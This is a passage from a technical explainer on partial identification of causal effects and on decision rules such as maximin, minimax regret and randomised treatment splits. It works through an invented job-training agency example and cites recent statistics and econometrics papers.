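The agency might assume that training never prevents anyone from finding a job, which economists call monotone treatment response. The 15 people who found work without training would then also find it with training. Employment would be at least 50% if everyone trained and at most 50% if no one did, so the effect could not be negative. This assumption fails if the course takes up months that some people would have spent finding a job.

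Monotone treatment selection assumes that the people who train would do at least as well on average as the others, both if everyone trained and if no one did. Under this assumption, since 70% of trainees find work, at most 70% of the others would find work if they trained. The assumption is plausible if motivated people sign up, but not if the agency sends its weakest applicants on the course.

With both assumptions, the effect lies between 0 points (its value under graph B) and 40 points (its value under graph A). The range still includes the 15 points needed to justify the cost. Bellot applies the same assumptions to a similar job-training table in which 40% of untrained people find work. There, the assumption that training harms nobody raises the lowest possible employment rate under universal training from 35% to 55%.

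Another approach is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden traits influence who trains. In a version that Bellot takes from earlier work by Zhiqiang Tan, the analyst assumes that each response type's odds of training differ from the whole population's odds by a factor of at most Λ. The overall odds in the agency's population are one to one. If Λ is 1, every type is equally likely to train, so the raw comparison is correct and the effect is 40 points. If Λ is 3, between 25% and 75% of each type train, and the effect lies between −7 and 60 points.

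| Assumption | Employment if everyone trains | Employment if no one trains | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% to 85% | 15% to 65% | −30 to 70 |
| Training harms nobody's chances | 50% to 85% | 15% to 50% | 0 to 70 |
| Trainees would do at least as well as others | 35% to 70% | 30% to 65% | −30 to 40 |
| Both of these | 50% to 70% | 30% to 50% | 0 to 40 |
| Λ is at most 3 | 47% to 80% | 20% to 53% | −7 to 60 |

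The agency can also work backwards from its decision. For Λ up to 7/3, the lowest possible effect is 70 − 30Λ points. This exceeds 15 when Λ is below about 1.83, which means that between 35% and 65% of each type train. So the agency could accept graph C and still train everyone if it were confident that hidden traits influenced training no more strongly than that. Zero effect becomes possible at Λ = 7/3. In that case, training makes no difference to anyone, and 70% of the people who would find work anyway choose to train.

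Some assumptions contradict the data. Bellot tries assuming that the population contains at most three types of people, where a type includes both whether someone trains and how they respond. The table has four occupied cells and each type fits into only one, so no model with at most three types can match the table, and Bellot's software returns no range. An agency that got this result would know that it had to drop an assumption.

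### Using an instrument

An instrument is a variable that influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Distance from the training centre could be an instrument. In the earlier example, 70% of people near the centre train, compared with 30% of those farther away. Apart from its effect on training, distance makes no difference to who finds work.

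Manski's argument applies to each group separately. Of every 100 people nearby, 70 train and 49 of those find work, so training everyone nearby would result in 49% to 79% employment. For people far away, the range is 21% to 91%. If distance is a valid instrument, the two groups contain the same mix of response types, so both ranges must hold for everyone, which leaves 49% to 79%. The same steps give 21% to 51% employment if no one trains, so the effect of training is between −2 and 58 percentage points.

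The remaining width comes from people whose training doesn't depend on distance. Suppose nobody trains only when they live far away. Then 30% of people train wherever they live, 30% never train, and 40% train only if they live nearby. Employment is 58% nearby and 42% far away, and that last group must account for the whole 16-point gap. Training therefore raises their employment by 16/0.4 = 40 points on average. We can't learn from the instrument what would happen to the other 60% of the population if their training changed, so the range is 60 points wide.

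In 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed how to calculate bounds for this kind of problem. A person's training can depend on a yes-or-no instrument in four ways (always train, never train, train only when encouraged, train only when not encouraged). Pairing these with the four response types gives 16 combinations. The unknowns are the shares of people in each combination, which can't be negative, must add up to one, and must reproduce the observed table for people near and far. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the lowest and highest employment rates that these conditions allow. For some tables, the resulting range is narrower than the overlap of Manski's bounds.

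In Bellot's example, a programme randomly offers enrolment. An analyst who knows only the order of the variables can bound the success rate under universal enrolment between 0.154 and 0.705. Treating the offer as an instrument narrows the range to between 0.283 and 0.615. This narrower range would stay the same if a hidden cause affected both the offer and enrolment but not the outcome.

*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) explains that more detailed knowledge of the graph generally narrows the bounds, because the graph's conditional independences rule out some models. The bounds can also depend heavily on which variables the hidden cause influences. In Bellot's example, a treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable, such as skill. If a hidden cause influences the treatment, the skill and the outcome, the effect is between −48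 and 52 points. If it influences only the treatment and the skill, the effect is between −8 and 12 points.

These calculations can be much harder in larger graphs, because some conditions involve products of unknown shares. Bellot's criterion lets an analyst check from the graph whether a single linear program gives the sharp bounds. It applies to graphs in which each group of variables connected by hidden causes involves at most two such causes.

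### Listing the effects across an equivalence class

IDA, which Marloes Maathuis, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2009, calculates an effect for each graph in an equivalence class. The methods above start from a single graph or from no graph.

IDA uses the fact that, without hidden common causes, adjusting for the parents of the treatment X is enough. In a linear model, the analyst takes one graph from the class and regresses Y on X and X's parents in that graph. The coefficient of X is its total effect on Y in that graph. If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero.

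Suppose hours of training X, skill Z and wages Y follow a linear model with Gaussian noise, and the class contains X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y. If X → Z → Y is true, each extra hour raises skill by b, and each extra unit of skill raises wages by c. X has no parents in that graph, so the analyst regresses wages on hours alone and gets bc. In the other two graphs, Z is a parent of X, so the analyst adds skill to the regression. Hours and wages are independent once skill is known, so the coefficient of hours becomes zero. Ni works through the same chain and also finds that the possible effects are 0 and bc.

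This result is a set of two values, unlike Manski's continuous range. If b is 0.5 and c is 4, an hour of training adds either 2 or nothing to wages. An effect of 1 is impossible under all three graphs. The analyst needs only two regressions for the three graphs, because X has the same parent in two of them.

Sometimes every graph in a class implies the same effect. Emilija Perković proved a test for this in 2020, and Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2025) reproduce it in *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*. The analyst looks in the diagram of the class for a path from X to Y that starts with an undirected line and has no arrow pointing back towards X. For a single treatment, the effect is identified exactly when there is no such path.

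The diagram X — Z — Y does not meet this condition. But if the agency knows that people took the skill test after training, the first arrow must be X → Z. The second must then be Z → Y, because Y → Z would create a v-structure and put the graph in a different equivalence class. The effect is therefore bc.

### Allowing for hidden causes

From the agency's two-variable table, IDA would return effects of 0 points under graph B and 40 points under graph A. It leaves out graph C because it assumes no hidden common causes. Partial ancestral graphs can represent equivalence classes without that assumption.

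*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) explains the notation. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct or indirect cause of Y in every member of the class. An arrowhead or plain tail at the end of a link appears in every member, while a circle marks an end where members differ. An arrow is visible if no member contains a hidden common cause of the two variables it joins. The agency's table gives X o–o Y, which has a circle at each end and covers A, B and C.

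Jaber and colleagues developed an algorithm for calculating an effect from this diagram. It finds groups of variables that hidden causes might connect, then breaks the effect into smaller pieces that the observed distribution may determine. It succeeds in some cases where adjusting for other variables fails. Later versions are complete, meaning they find the effect whenever the whole class identifies it.

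The distance example shows how data can rule out a hidden cause. Suppose that motivation influenced both training and work. People who live far away and train anyway would tend to be more motivated than nearby trainees, so distance would be related to work among trainees. In the agency's invented figures, distance and work are unrelated in that group. Once the agency added that training cannot affect distance, the algorithm would therefore make the arrow from training to work visible, and the effect would be the raw difference of 40 points.

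But the same figures gave a range of −2 to 58 points when the agency treated distance as an instrument. The difference comes from faithfulness, the no-cancellation assumption that the PC algorithm also makes. Faithfulness rules out a possibility that the instrument calculation allows, which is that a strong hidden cause produced exactly these figures because its effects on different types of people cancelled out. With only 200 records, the agency also couldn't distinguish an exact cancellation from a near one, so it should be cautious about replacing the range with a single number.

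When the algorithm can't calculate an effect, *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (Bellot, 2023) bounds the pieces that remain. For the agency's two-variable table, this gives the same bounds as Manski's. It helps more when other variables are available. In one of Bellot's examples, the agent sets three variables but only one of them, Z, might share a hidden cause with the outcome. The width of Manski's bounds is one minus the share of people who already have all three chosen values, and the width of Bellot's is one minus the share who already have the chosen value of Z. If these shares are one eighth and one half, the width falls from 0.875 to 0.5.

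Bellot also estimates the effect of inactivating a protein, PKC, on three other proteins in a cell:

| Activity of the three proteins | Bounds on the probability | Value under the accepted network |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 0.0214 to 0.0864 | 0.0441 |
| All high | 0.1120 to 0.3115 | 0.1861 |

Both values fall inside the bounds, although Bellot's method doesn't use the accepted network. But the calculation assumes that the learned diagram and the observed frequencies are exact. It also assumes faithfulness, without which the method can't narrow Manski's bounds. The bounds may be wider than necessary, because nobody has shown that they are sharp in general.

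An agent could try to get sharper bounds by listing every graph in the class and bounding the effect in each. Bellot proves that many of these graphs are redundant for this purpose, but still judges the approach impractical beyond a handful of variables.

### Several candidate classes

All of these methods take the equivalence class as known. In practice, an algorithm may return several classes that fit equally well, or miss a link because the sample is small. Teh and colleagues give a test for whether the effect is nevertheless the same in all of them. The effect must first be identified within each class, by Perković's test. For a single treatment, every pair of classes must then meet at least one of these conditions:

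- If the treatment is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome in either class, it has the same parents in both.
- After the analyst deletes the arrows into the treatment and keeps only the outcome and its causes, the two remaining diagrams are equivalent.

Suppose the agency can't tell whether age and distance are linked, but knows that both affect work only through training. Once it deletes the arrows into training, training is the only remaining cause of work, so the agency doesn't need to know whether age and distance are linked.

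Classes can even differ on whether the treatment causes the outcome. In an example from Teh and colleagues, one class has a causal path from the treatment to the outcome and the other has none. The treatment has no parents in either class, so its effect is given by its raw association with the outcome. The two variables are independent, so the effect is zero in both classes. In the first class, this is because the influences along the path cancel.

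Passing the test guarantees a single effect for any distribution that fits all the candidate classes. Failing it doesn't prove that the effects differ, because Teh and colleagues haven't shown that their conditions are necessary.

### What sampling error adds

*Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) uses bounds to describe the uncertainty that remains even when the observed distribution is known exactly, whereas a confidence interval allows for sampling error.

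Suppose the agency's table comes from 200 records. The upper end of the effect's range is the share of people in two of the table's cells, 70%. Both ends of the range have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the effect under graph C runs from about −35 to 75 points. With 20,000 records, it runs from about −30.5 to 70.5. Sampling error adds about 11 points to the interval's width with 200 records and 1 point with 20,000, and the other 100 points remain in both cases.

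These intervals extend 1.645 standard errors beyond each bound instead of the usual 1.96. Guido Imbens and Manski explained in 2004 that this is enough when the range is wide, because the true effect can't be close to both ends at once, so the interval can miss it on only one side. Bellot's software uses their approach. In an example with 1,640 people and the assumption that training harms nobody, the bounds on employment are 0.641 to 0.866 and the 95% interval is 0.622 to 0.881.

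Sampling error can also lead an agent to choose the wrong graph. In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) studies how much longer an interval must be to allow for this possibility. Zhao calls an interval honest if it contains the true effect with at least the stated probability under every model being considered. The results apply to linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes.

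Suppose the agency has data on distance, hours of training, skill and wages. A regression of wages on hours alone gives a coefficient of 0.5, and including skill reduces it to 0.3. The right coefficient depends on the direction of the arrow between training and skill, as it did with the drug and blood pressure. The effect is 0.3 if skill influences how long people train, and 0.5 if training raises skill. The agency can use distance to tell which is true, because people who live nearby will have more skill only if training raises it.

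When distance barely influences training, the two cases look almost the same, so the agency can't tell which way the arrow runs, even though the two possible effects are still 0.2 apart. Zhao calls such a weak link malignant. Zhao calls a weak link between training and skill benign, because choosing the wrong graph would hardly matter. If an extra hour of training were associated with only 0.05 more skill instead of 0.5, the two possible effects would be 0.3 and 0.32.

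To classify a weak link, the analyst deletes it and checks whether the effect is still identified in the resulting class and in every other class that could explain the same data. If it is, the link is benign, and an honest interval needs to be at most a limited factor longer than the interval of someone who knows the graph. In large samples, it often need not be longer at all. Zhao finds that it need not be for 8,186 of the 8,426 combinations of a five-variable graph and a benign link.

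If the link is malignant, the ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the sample size. Collecting a hundred times as much data can shorten the interval tenfold for an analyst who knows the graph, but it may not shorten the interval at all for an honest analyst who doesn't, because that interval has to include both 0.3 and 0.5.

The agency can avoid this problem by reporting a set instead of a single interval. Zhao proves that the union of the ordinary intervals from all the candidate graphs is honest and stays within a fixed multiple of the ideal length. The agency might then report "0.28 to 0.32, or 0.48 to 0.52". This set shows that the uncertainty is about the graph, and it rules out an effect of 0.4.

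The proof assumes that the list contains the true graph. If the agent used the data to make the list, it also has to allow for the chance that it left the true graph out. Ni describes a method by Wang and colleagues that splits the permitted 5% error in half. One half covers the risk of discarding the true causal order of the variables, and the other covers errors in estimating the effects under the remaining orders. The resulting range of effects includes zero whenever one of those orders puts the outcome before the treatment.

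### Combining the graphs' ranges

The agency now has a value for each option under graphs A and B and a range under C. It can combine them by taking the union, which keeps every value that at least one graph allows. Or it can average them as in Stern's formula, working out the lowest and highest averages that the range under C permits. With weights of 0.4 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.3 on C, the results are:

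| Option | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C | Union | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 55 | 35 | 20 to 70 | 20 to 70 | 38.5 to 53.5 |
| Train no one | 30 | 50 | 15 to 65 | 15 to 65 | 31.5 to 46.5 |
| Leave people to choose | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

If everyone is trained, the lowest possible average is 0.4 × 55 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.3 × 20 = 38.5. Replacing 20 with 70 gives the highest, 53.5.

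The union does not need probabilities, but it can leave some of the agency's knowledge unused. Here it is the same as the range under C, so it won't change unless the agency removes C from the list. Evidence about A and B makes no difference, and neither does becoming 99% sure that C is false. The union also becomes hard to calculate with many variables. Bellot and Dhir (2026) suggest it for two variables in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, but warn that it is difficult to extend to larger systems.

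The weighted average has a narrower range because C has only 30% of the weight. The range is 0.3 × 50 = 15 wide, and it would be 5 wide if C had 10% of the weight. But it describes what the options are worth on average, given the agency's probabilities. If C is true, training everyone could still be worth as little as 20 or as much as 70.

With these weights, training everyone could be worth anywhere from 8 less to 22 more than training no one, so the agency still needs a rule for choosing. It could settle the choice by adding the assumption that training harms nobody's chances. Under that assumption, training everyone is worth at least 35 under C, and training no one is worth at most 50. The weighted averages become 43 to 53.5 for training everyone and 31.5 to 42 for training no one. Training everyone is then better than both alternatives, whatever the true effect under C is.

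That result is fragile, though. If the agency moved 5 percentage points of probability from A to B, training everyone could be worth as little as 42 and training no one as much as 43.

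## Choosing with bounds or without agreed probabilities

With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on graphs A, B and C, the agency still could not tell whether training everyone was better than training no one, because the effect under C has no single value. It may also be unwilling to give the graphs exact probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the rules often disagree, and each faces serious objections.

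### Dominance, maximin and minimax regret

Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree an agent should respect dominance. One action weakly dominates another if it is at least as good under every possibility and better under at least one. If training cost 45 per trainee, training no one would dominate the other two options under graphs A and B. At the actual cost of 15, no option dominates another, so the agency needs a further rule.

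Maximin tells the agent to choose the action whose worst expected utility across the candidates is highest. Minimax regret uses a different worst case. The regret of action a under graph G is how far a falls short of the best action for that graph:

R(a, G) = max over a′ of V(do(a′), G) − V(do(a), G).

The agent finds each action's largest regret across the graphs and chooses the action for which it is smallest. With only graphs A and B on the list, the figures are:

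| Option | Value under A | Value under B | Worst value | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 55 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Train no one | 30 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Leave people to choose | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Both rules favour leaving people to choose, but they can easily disagree. Suppose the agency also considers a recession in which 25% of people find work whether or not they train. Training everyone would then be worth 10, training no one 25, and leaving people to choose 17.5. These are now each option's worst value, so under maximin the agency should train no one. The regrets in a recession are 15, 0 and 7.5, the same as under graph B, so minimax regret still favours leaving people to choose. Regret includes only losses that the agency could have avoided by acting differently, so it leaves out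 those caused by the recession itself.

### Rules for a set of credences

Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities. An agency that can place its credence in graph A between 0.3 and 0.5 can use that range, for example by finding each option's lowest expected utility within it and choosing the option whose lowest value is highest. Training everyone is worth at least 41 (at a credence of 0.3), training no one at least 40 (at 0.5), and leaving people to choose 42.5, so by this rule the agency should leave people to choose.

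This rule becomes ordinary averaging if the set contains a single credence, and maximin if the credence could be anything from 0 to 1. The best choice can therefore depend on how wide the set is. If the agency could narrow its credence to between 0.4 and 0.5, training everyone would be worth at least 43 and would be the best choice. The rule also applies when the graphs have exact probabilities but an effect does not have an exact value. With the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the lowest averages are 38.5 for training everyone and 31.5 for training no one, so leaving people to choose is again the best choice.

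The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test, E-admissibility, in 1974. An action passes if at least one credence in the set makes it best. If the set contains every credence in A from 0.3 to 0.5, training no one is best below 0.375 and training everyone is best above it, so both pass. Leaving people to choose also passes, but only because all three options tie at exactly 0.375.

The two rules disagree if leaving people to choose has an administrative cost of 0.5 per person, which lowers its value to 42. Its worst expected utility is still the highest of the three options, but no credence makes it best, so it is no longer E-admissible. Excluding it has some justification, because training a random half of the people and barring the rest would be worth 42.5 under both graphs.

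Whether the set has gaps can also matter. If one expert's credence in A is 0.3 and another's is 0.5, the agency might use a set that contains only those two numbers. Leaving people to choose isn't the best option under either number, so it isn't E-admissible. Adding the numbers between them would make it E-admissible but would not change any option's worst expected utility. *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, which deliberately allows sets with gaps, bases its decision theory on choice functions, which take a menu of options and return the ones the agent may choose, possibly more than one.

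### When the graph leaves only a range

Under graph C, training everyone is worth between 20 and 70, and training no one between 15 and 65. Training everyone has its largest regret if none of the people who don't train now would find work after training, and all the people who do train now would find work without it. Training everyone is then worth 20 and training no one 65, so the regret is 45. In the reverse case, training no one has a regret of 70 − 15 = 55. Leaving people to choose has a largest regret of 70 − 42.5 = 27.5 and a worst value of 42.5, so it remains the best plain option under both rules.

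If the agency could choose only between training everyone and training no one, it could follow Manski's rules for two treatments with bounds, where L and U are the lowest and highest values of each treatment. Under maximin, the agency picks the treatment with the higher L, which is training everyone (20 against 15). Under minimax regret, it picks the treatment with the smaller maximum regret, calculated as the other treatment's U minus its own L. This is again training everyone (45 against 55).

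### Why randomising reduces regret

The agency can reduce its maximum regret by splitting the population. Suppose it trains a random share q of people and bars the rest. Under graph A its regret is 25(1 − q), because it wrongly bars the rest, and under graph B it is 15q, because it wastes money on the people it trains. Both are 9.375 at q = 0.625, well below the 12.5 for leaving people to choose.

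Manski argues for such splits because assigning everyone to one treatment avoids one kind of error but risks the other for the whole population. A split makes both errors possible but limits the damage from each. The agency can get the same 62.5% trained without barring anyone from training. If it requires a random quarter of people to train and lets the rest choose, half of the rest will train, and the values under A and B are the same as before.

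For two treatments with bounds, Manski gives the share for treatment B, where A is the alternative, as

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

With the bounds under graph C, the share to train is 55/(55 + 45) = 55%, and the largest regret is 24.75. Requiring a random 10% to train and letting the rest choose gives the same largest regret. This is now only slightly better than letting everyone choose, where the largest regret is 27.5.

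Randomising has no such advantage under the other rules. An agent that averages over the graphs values a random mix at the average of its components, which can't exceed the best of them. Under maximin with A and B, the best mix is to train half the people, which is worth 42.5, the same as letting them choose.

The decision is harder if the agency can't split the population, for example because the law requires it to treat everyone alike. It could still choose at random, with a 62.5% chance of training everyone and a 37.5% chance of training no one. Its expected regret before the draw would be at most 9.375 under either graph. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, treat this as equivalent to splitting the population, since only average welfare matters in their model.

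But the agency's regret after the spin could be 15 or 25, depending on where the wheel stops. If it stops at "train no one", the largest regret of going ahead is 25, while that of spinning again is still 9.375. By the same reasoning that led it to spin the wheel, the agency now seems to have grounds to spin again, whatever the result. So an agent can use randomisation for a one-off choice only if it commits to the result before the spin and cares about its expected regret at that point. The wheel doesn't protect an agent that cares about how badly things could turn out afterwards, though a split would.

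### Rules that use sample data

So far the agency has known the shares in its table exactly. If it has only a sample, it needs a decision rule that gives an action for every data set it might see. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging such rules by their average results over repeated samples. Manski explains that a rule's expected regret is then the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that choice. If training everyone is better by 5 per person and a rule rejects it in 30% of samples, the rule's expected regret is 1.5 per person. Hypothesis tests typically allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, however large the losses would be.

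Montiel Olea and colleagues study choices between a status quo and a new policy when the data don't show which is better. They assume that the estimates are normally distributed with known variance and that welfare is proportional to the share of people who get the new policy. They also assume that, for a range of possible averages in the data, the bounds on the policy's benefit include both positive and negative values.

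Their first theorem is that every decision rule in this setting is admissible, meaning that no other rule dominates it. This includes absurd rules, such as adopting the policy only when the estimates look bad. To see why, suppose another rule dominated this one, and take averages compatible with both benefit and harm. The dominating rule must give the policy to at least as many people on average if the policy is beneficial, and to at most as many if it is harmful. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the two rules must treat the same share on average. With normal data, two rules that agree on this share over a whole range of averages must be the same rule.

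The normal distribution, or another that puts no limit on the size of errors, is important here because it means no estimate can prove whether the policy is beneficial. Suppose instead that an estimate is never off by more than 1, and the true benefit is always within 1 of what is being estimated. An estimate above 2 then proves that the policy is beneficial, and a rule that still tosses a coin is dominated.

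The second theorem gives two conditions under which keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin rule. The first is that the new policy is no better than the status quo in at least one possible state of the world. The second is that the status quo's lowest welfare over those states is the same as its lowest welfare over all states, which is always true when the value of the status quo is known. If the agency takes the value of leaving people to choose as 42.5, it can therefore follow maximin without looking at its records. If both policies could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically doesn't rule out anything.

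For minimax regret, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, state the result in its simplest form. Let μ* be the true net benefit of the policy, and let μ be the part of it that unlimited data would reveal. The agent knows only that μ* is within k of μ, and it has a normally distributed estimate of μ with standard error σ. The best rule depends on how k compares with σ:

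- If k is at most σ√(π/2), about 1.25σ, the agent should adopt the policy for everyone when the estimate is positive and for no one when it is negative.
- If k is larger, the agent can treat no one when the estimate is below −k*, everyone when it is above k*, and a share (estimate + k*)/(2k*) in between. The cut-off k* lies between 0 and k and solves k* = k(1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is close to k only when σ is small compared with k.

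In the first case the agent acts as though k were zero, because noise in the estimate already randomises its choice. Suppose k is 50 and μ is −1, so that the true benefit could be as high as 49. If the estimate is very precise, an agent that follows the estimate's sign will almost always reject the policy and could lose 49. Treating 49% of people would limit the loss to about 25. If the estimate is very noisy, an agent that follows the sign already adopts the policy in nearly half of samples.

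The agency's choice between training everyone and training no one under graph C falls into the second case. The effect lies between −30 and 70 points, so the net benefit after subtracting the cost lies between −45 and 55. The estimate is therefore 5, and k is 50. With 200 records, σ is only about 3.2, so the cut-off k* is almost exactly 50. The share to train is then (5 + 50)/100 = 55%, as in Manski's formula.

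*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extends an earlier version of this result by Jörg Stoye to many estimates and to unknowns as complex as whole curves. The rule is based on a weighted sum of the estimates, and it randomises only if the bounds are wide relative to the sampling error. Yata assumes that the set of possible truths is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members, and that it also contains each member's mirror image. The second condition can fail under ordinary assumptions. If the agency assumed that each extra hour of training helps less than the one before, the mirror image would be a curve on which each extra hour helps more than the one before, which the assumption rules out.

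Yata applied the rule to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso that had ranked 293 villages and built schools in the top 132. He considered whether to build in the best 20% of the villages that had missed out. Data near the cut-off are little help in predicting results further down the ranking unless one assumes a limit on how quickly results can change with rank. For a plausible range of such limits, Yata found that building more schools was not cost-effective.

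There is often more than one minimax-regret rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in Yata's setting there are infinitely many if the bounds are wide enough and at least one minimax-regret rule treats half the people on average when the data are uninformative and has its largest regret in that case. One of the alternatives treats a share Φ(estimate/√(2k²/π − σ²)). For the agency, this share is also about 55%. But when σ is small and the estimate equals k, the agency would treat everyone under the first rule and 89% under the second. Any mixture of the two is also a minimax-regret rule.

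Every minimax-regret rule that depends only on Yata's weighted sum and never treats fewer people when that sum is larger randomises for at least some data. Without these restrictions, an agent could avoid an explicit lottery by letting, say, a distant decimal place of the estimate determine the choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues see little value in such rules. They recommend the rule with the cut-off k* because it randomises over the narrowest range of data, which matters to policymakers who dislike treating similar people differently.

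Under this rule, the agent can also treat everyone despite some doubt about the sign of the benefit. If the estimate is 5 with a standard error of 5, the agent should treat everyone as long as k is no more than about 7.3, even though the estimated bounds include harm when k is above 5.

Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to college subsidies in Colombia, asking whether the government should raise the required ability score. The estimated net benefit of raising it was about −$6,350 per affected student. In five of their nine cases, the recommendation was not to raise it. The other four cases combined a larger rise with letting the programme's effect vary more with ability, and there the recommended probability of raising the score was between 6% and 24%. Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that their limits on how fast the effect can vary are ad hoc. They also had to treat their estimates as exactly normal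 with known variance, and they say researchers have not yet agreed on how to justify such approximations when bounds are involved.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging it over samples, so that one large loss counts for more than several small ones. The best rule then always splits the population, even with no doubt about identification. The share to treat is

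exp(2a*t) / (exp(2a*t) + 1),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The number a* is about 1.23 when k is zero, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows relative to σ. With t = 1 and k = 0, the agent treats 92% of people. As the bounds widen, the share approaches a half. For the agency, a* is about 0.06 and the share is again 55%.

Squaring regret also distinguishes splitting the population from spinning a wheel to choose one option for everyone. If graph A is true, training 62.5% of people gives a squared regret of 9.375², or about 88. Spinning the wheel gives a 37.5% chance of a squared regret of 625, which averages about 234. An agency that accepted this criterion would have a reason to split the population, but not to choose for everyone at random.

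### Objections to the worst-case rules

The main objection to maximin is that a very unlikely graph can decide the choice. Suppose the agency is 99% sure of graph A. Training everyone then has an expected utility of 54.8, but under maximin the agency still leaves people to choose, for a utility of 42.5, because graph B is on the list. Minimax regret has the same fault to a lesser degree. It also ignores the 99%, but it takes account of how much the agency would give up if A were true. Removing very unlikely graphs from the list would help, but the choice may then depend on how unlikely a graph must be before the agency removes it.

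Neither rule protects the agency against a graph it left off the list. If it considers only A and B and trains a randomly chosen 62.5% of people, its calculated maximum regret is 9.375, but its actual regret could be as high as 28 if graph C is true.

Minimax regret has a problem of its own, which is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose someone offers the agency a longer course that costs 30 per trainee. If graph A is true, 95% of the people who take it find work, so giving it to everyone is worth 65. If B is true, it has no effect and is worth 20. The regrets become:

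| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Train no one | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Leave people to choose | 22.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Give everyone the longer course | 0 | 30 | 30 |

With the longer course on offer, the agency should switch from leaving people to choose to training everyone on the ordinary course, even though it doesn't want the longer one. A defender can say that the offer is relevant because it shows how much the agency could miss out on if training works. But someone who controls the list of options can then steer the agency by adding one that it will never choose. Averaging and maximin don't have this problem, because they value each option separately.

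Sets of credences cause problems when information arrives in stages. For example, the agency whose credence in A is between 0.3 and 0.5 may be about to see a survey. The result will be good with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. The best plan by worst-case expected utility is to train everyone after a good result and no one after a bad one. This plan has an expected utility of at least 44.3.

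If the result is bad, updating gives a credence in A between 0.22 and 0.4. Training no one is now worth at least 42, but leaving people to choose is worth 42.5, so the agency abandons its plan. If it had expected to do this, its original plan would have been worth only 42.65 in the worst case. The agency abandons the plan because it uses a different worst-case credence after each result. After a good result it worries that A is unlikely, and after a bad one it worries that A is likely, although no single credence it started with justifies both worries.

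*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) finds the same kind of conflict when the agent minimises its worst expected regret over a set of priors. In the problems it studies, the best rule chosen before seeing the data generally differs from the best action chosen afterwards, unless the set contains just one prior. Even after the data are in, randomising can be the only best choice if it is still unclear whether the treatment helps or harms. The paper doesn't argue for choosing before or after seeing the data. An agent can avoid the conflict by committing to its plan, but it then has to carry out an action that is no longer best by its own rule.

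E-admissibility does not rely on a single worst credence, but it often leaves more than one option. All three of the agency's options passed the test, so the agency would have to choose among them on other grounds, such as caution or cost.

### The dispute with Bayesians

Manski objects to averaging because the agent may have no credible basis for a prior. The objection is particularly strong here, because the agency's records can't correct a badly chosen prior over A and B. Graph C adds to the problem because the agency also needs a prior over the effect, and two priors that both fit the records can favor different options. If the agency treats all values within each option's range as equally likely, training everyone is worth 45 on average and training no one is worth 40. If it instead thinks training probably has no effect, training no one is better.

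Bayesians can fairly reply that worst-case rules don't really avoid priors. Qiu and Stoye explain that researchers find minimax-regret rules by imagining a game against a hostile opponent who picks the state of the world, possibly at random. The opponent's best strategy is a prior, and the minimax-regret rule is a best response to it. For graphs A and B, that prior gives A a probability of 0.375, the point at which the agency's options tie. If training cost 36 instead of 15, the opponent's probability for A would rise to 0.9, even though a more expensive course is no evidence that training works. A Bayesian would therefore say that the agency has adopted a prior after all and let the payoffs determine its beliefs.

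A defender of minimax regret can answer that this prior is a by-product of minimizing the maximum regret, not something the agency believes. Training 62.5% of people limits the agency's regret to 9.375 whichever of the two graphs is true. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.4 in A would train everyone and could face a regret of 15. Whether the lower limit is worth having depends on how much the agency trusts the 0.4.

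Bayesians can also appeal to a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility for some prior. Manski replies that the probabilities in this theorem only describe a pattern of choices and need not represent what the agent believes. The theorem also doesn't specify which prior to use, so an agency with no opinion about A and B could accept it and still not know what to do.

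In practice, a Bayesian would probably try a range of priors and see whether the choice changes. Without graph C, the agency only needs to judge whether A is more than 37.5% likely, which is much easier than finding its exact probability. If past trials or expert advice put the whole range on one side of 37.5%, every prior in it leads to the same choice, and there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of a worst-case rule. If the range still includes 37.5%, averaging alone can't determine the choice, and the agency must either pick a probability for A without much justification or use one of the other rules despite its faults.

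## Acting only where the plausible graphs agree that it is safe

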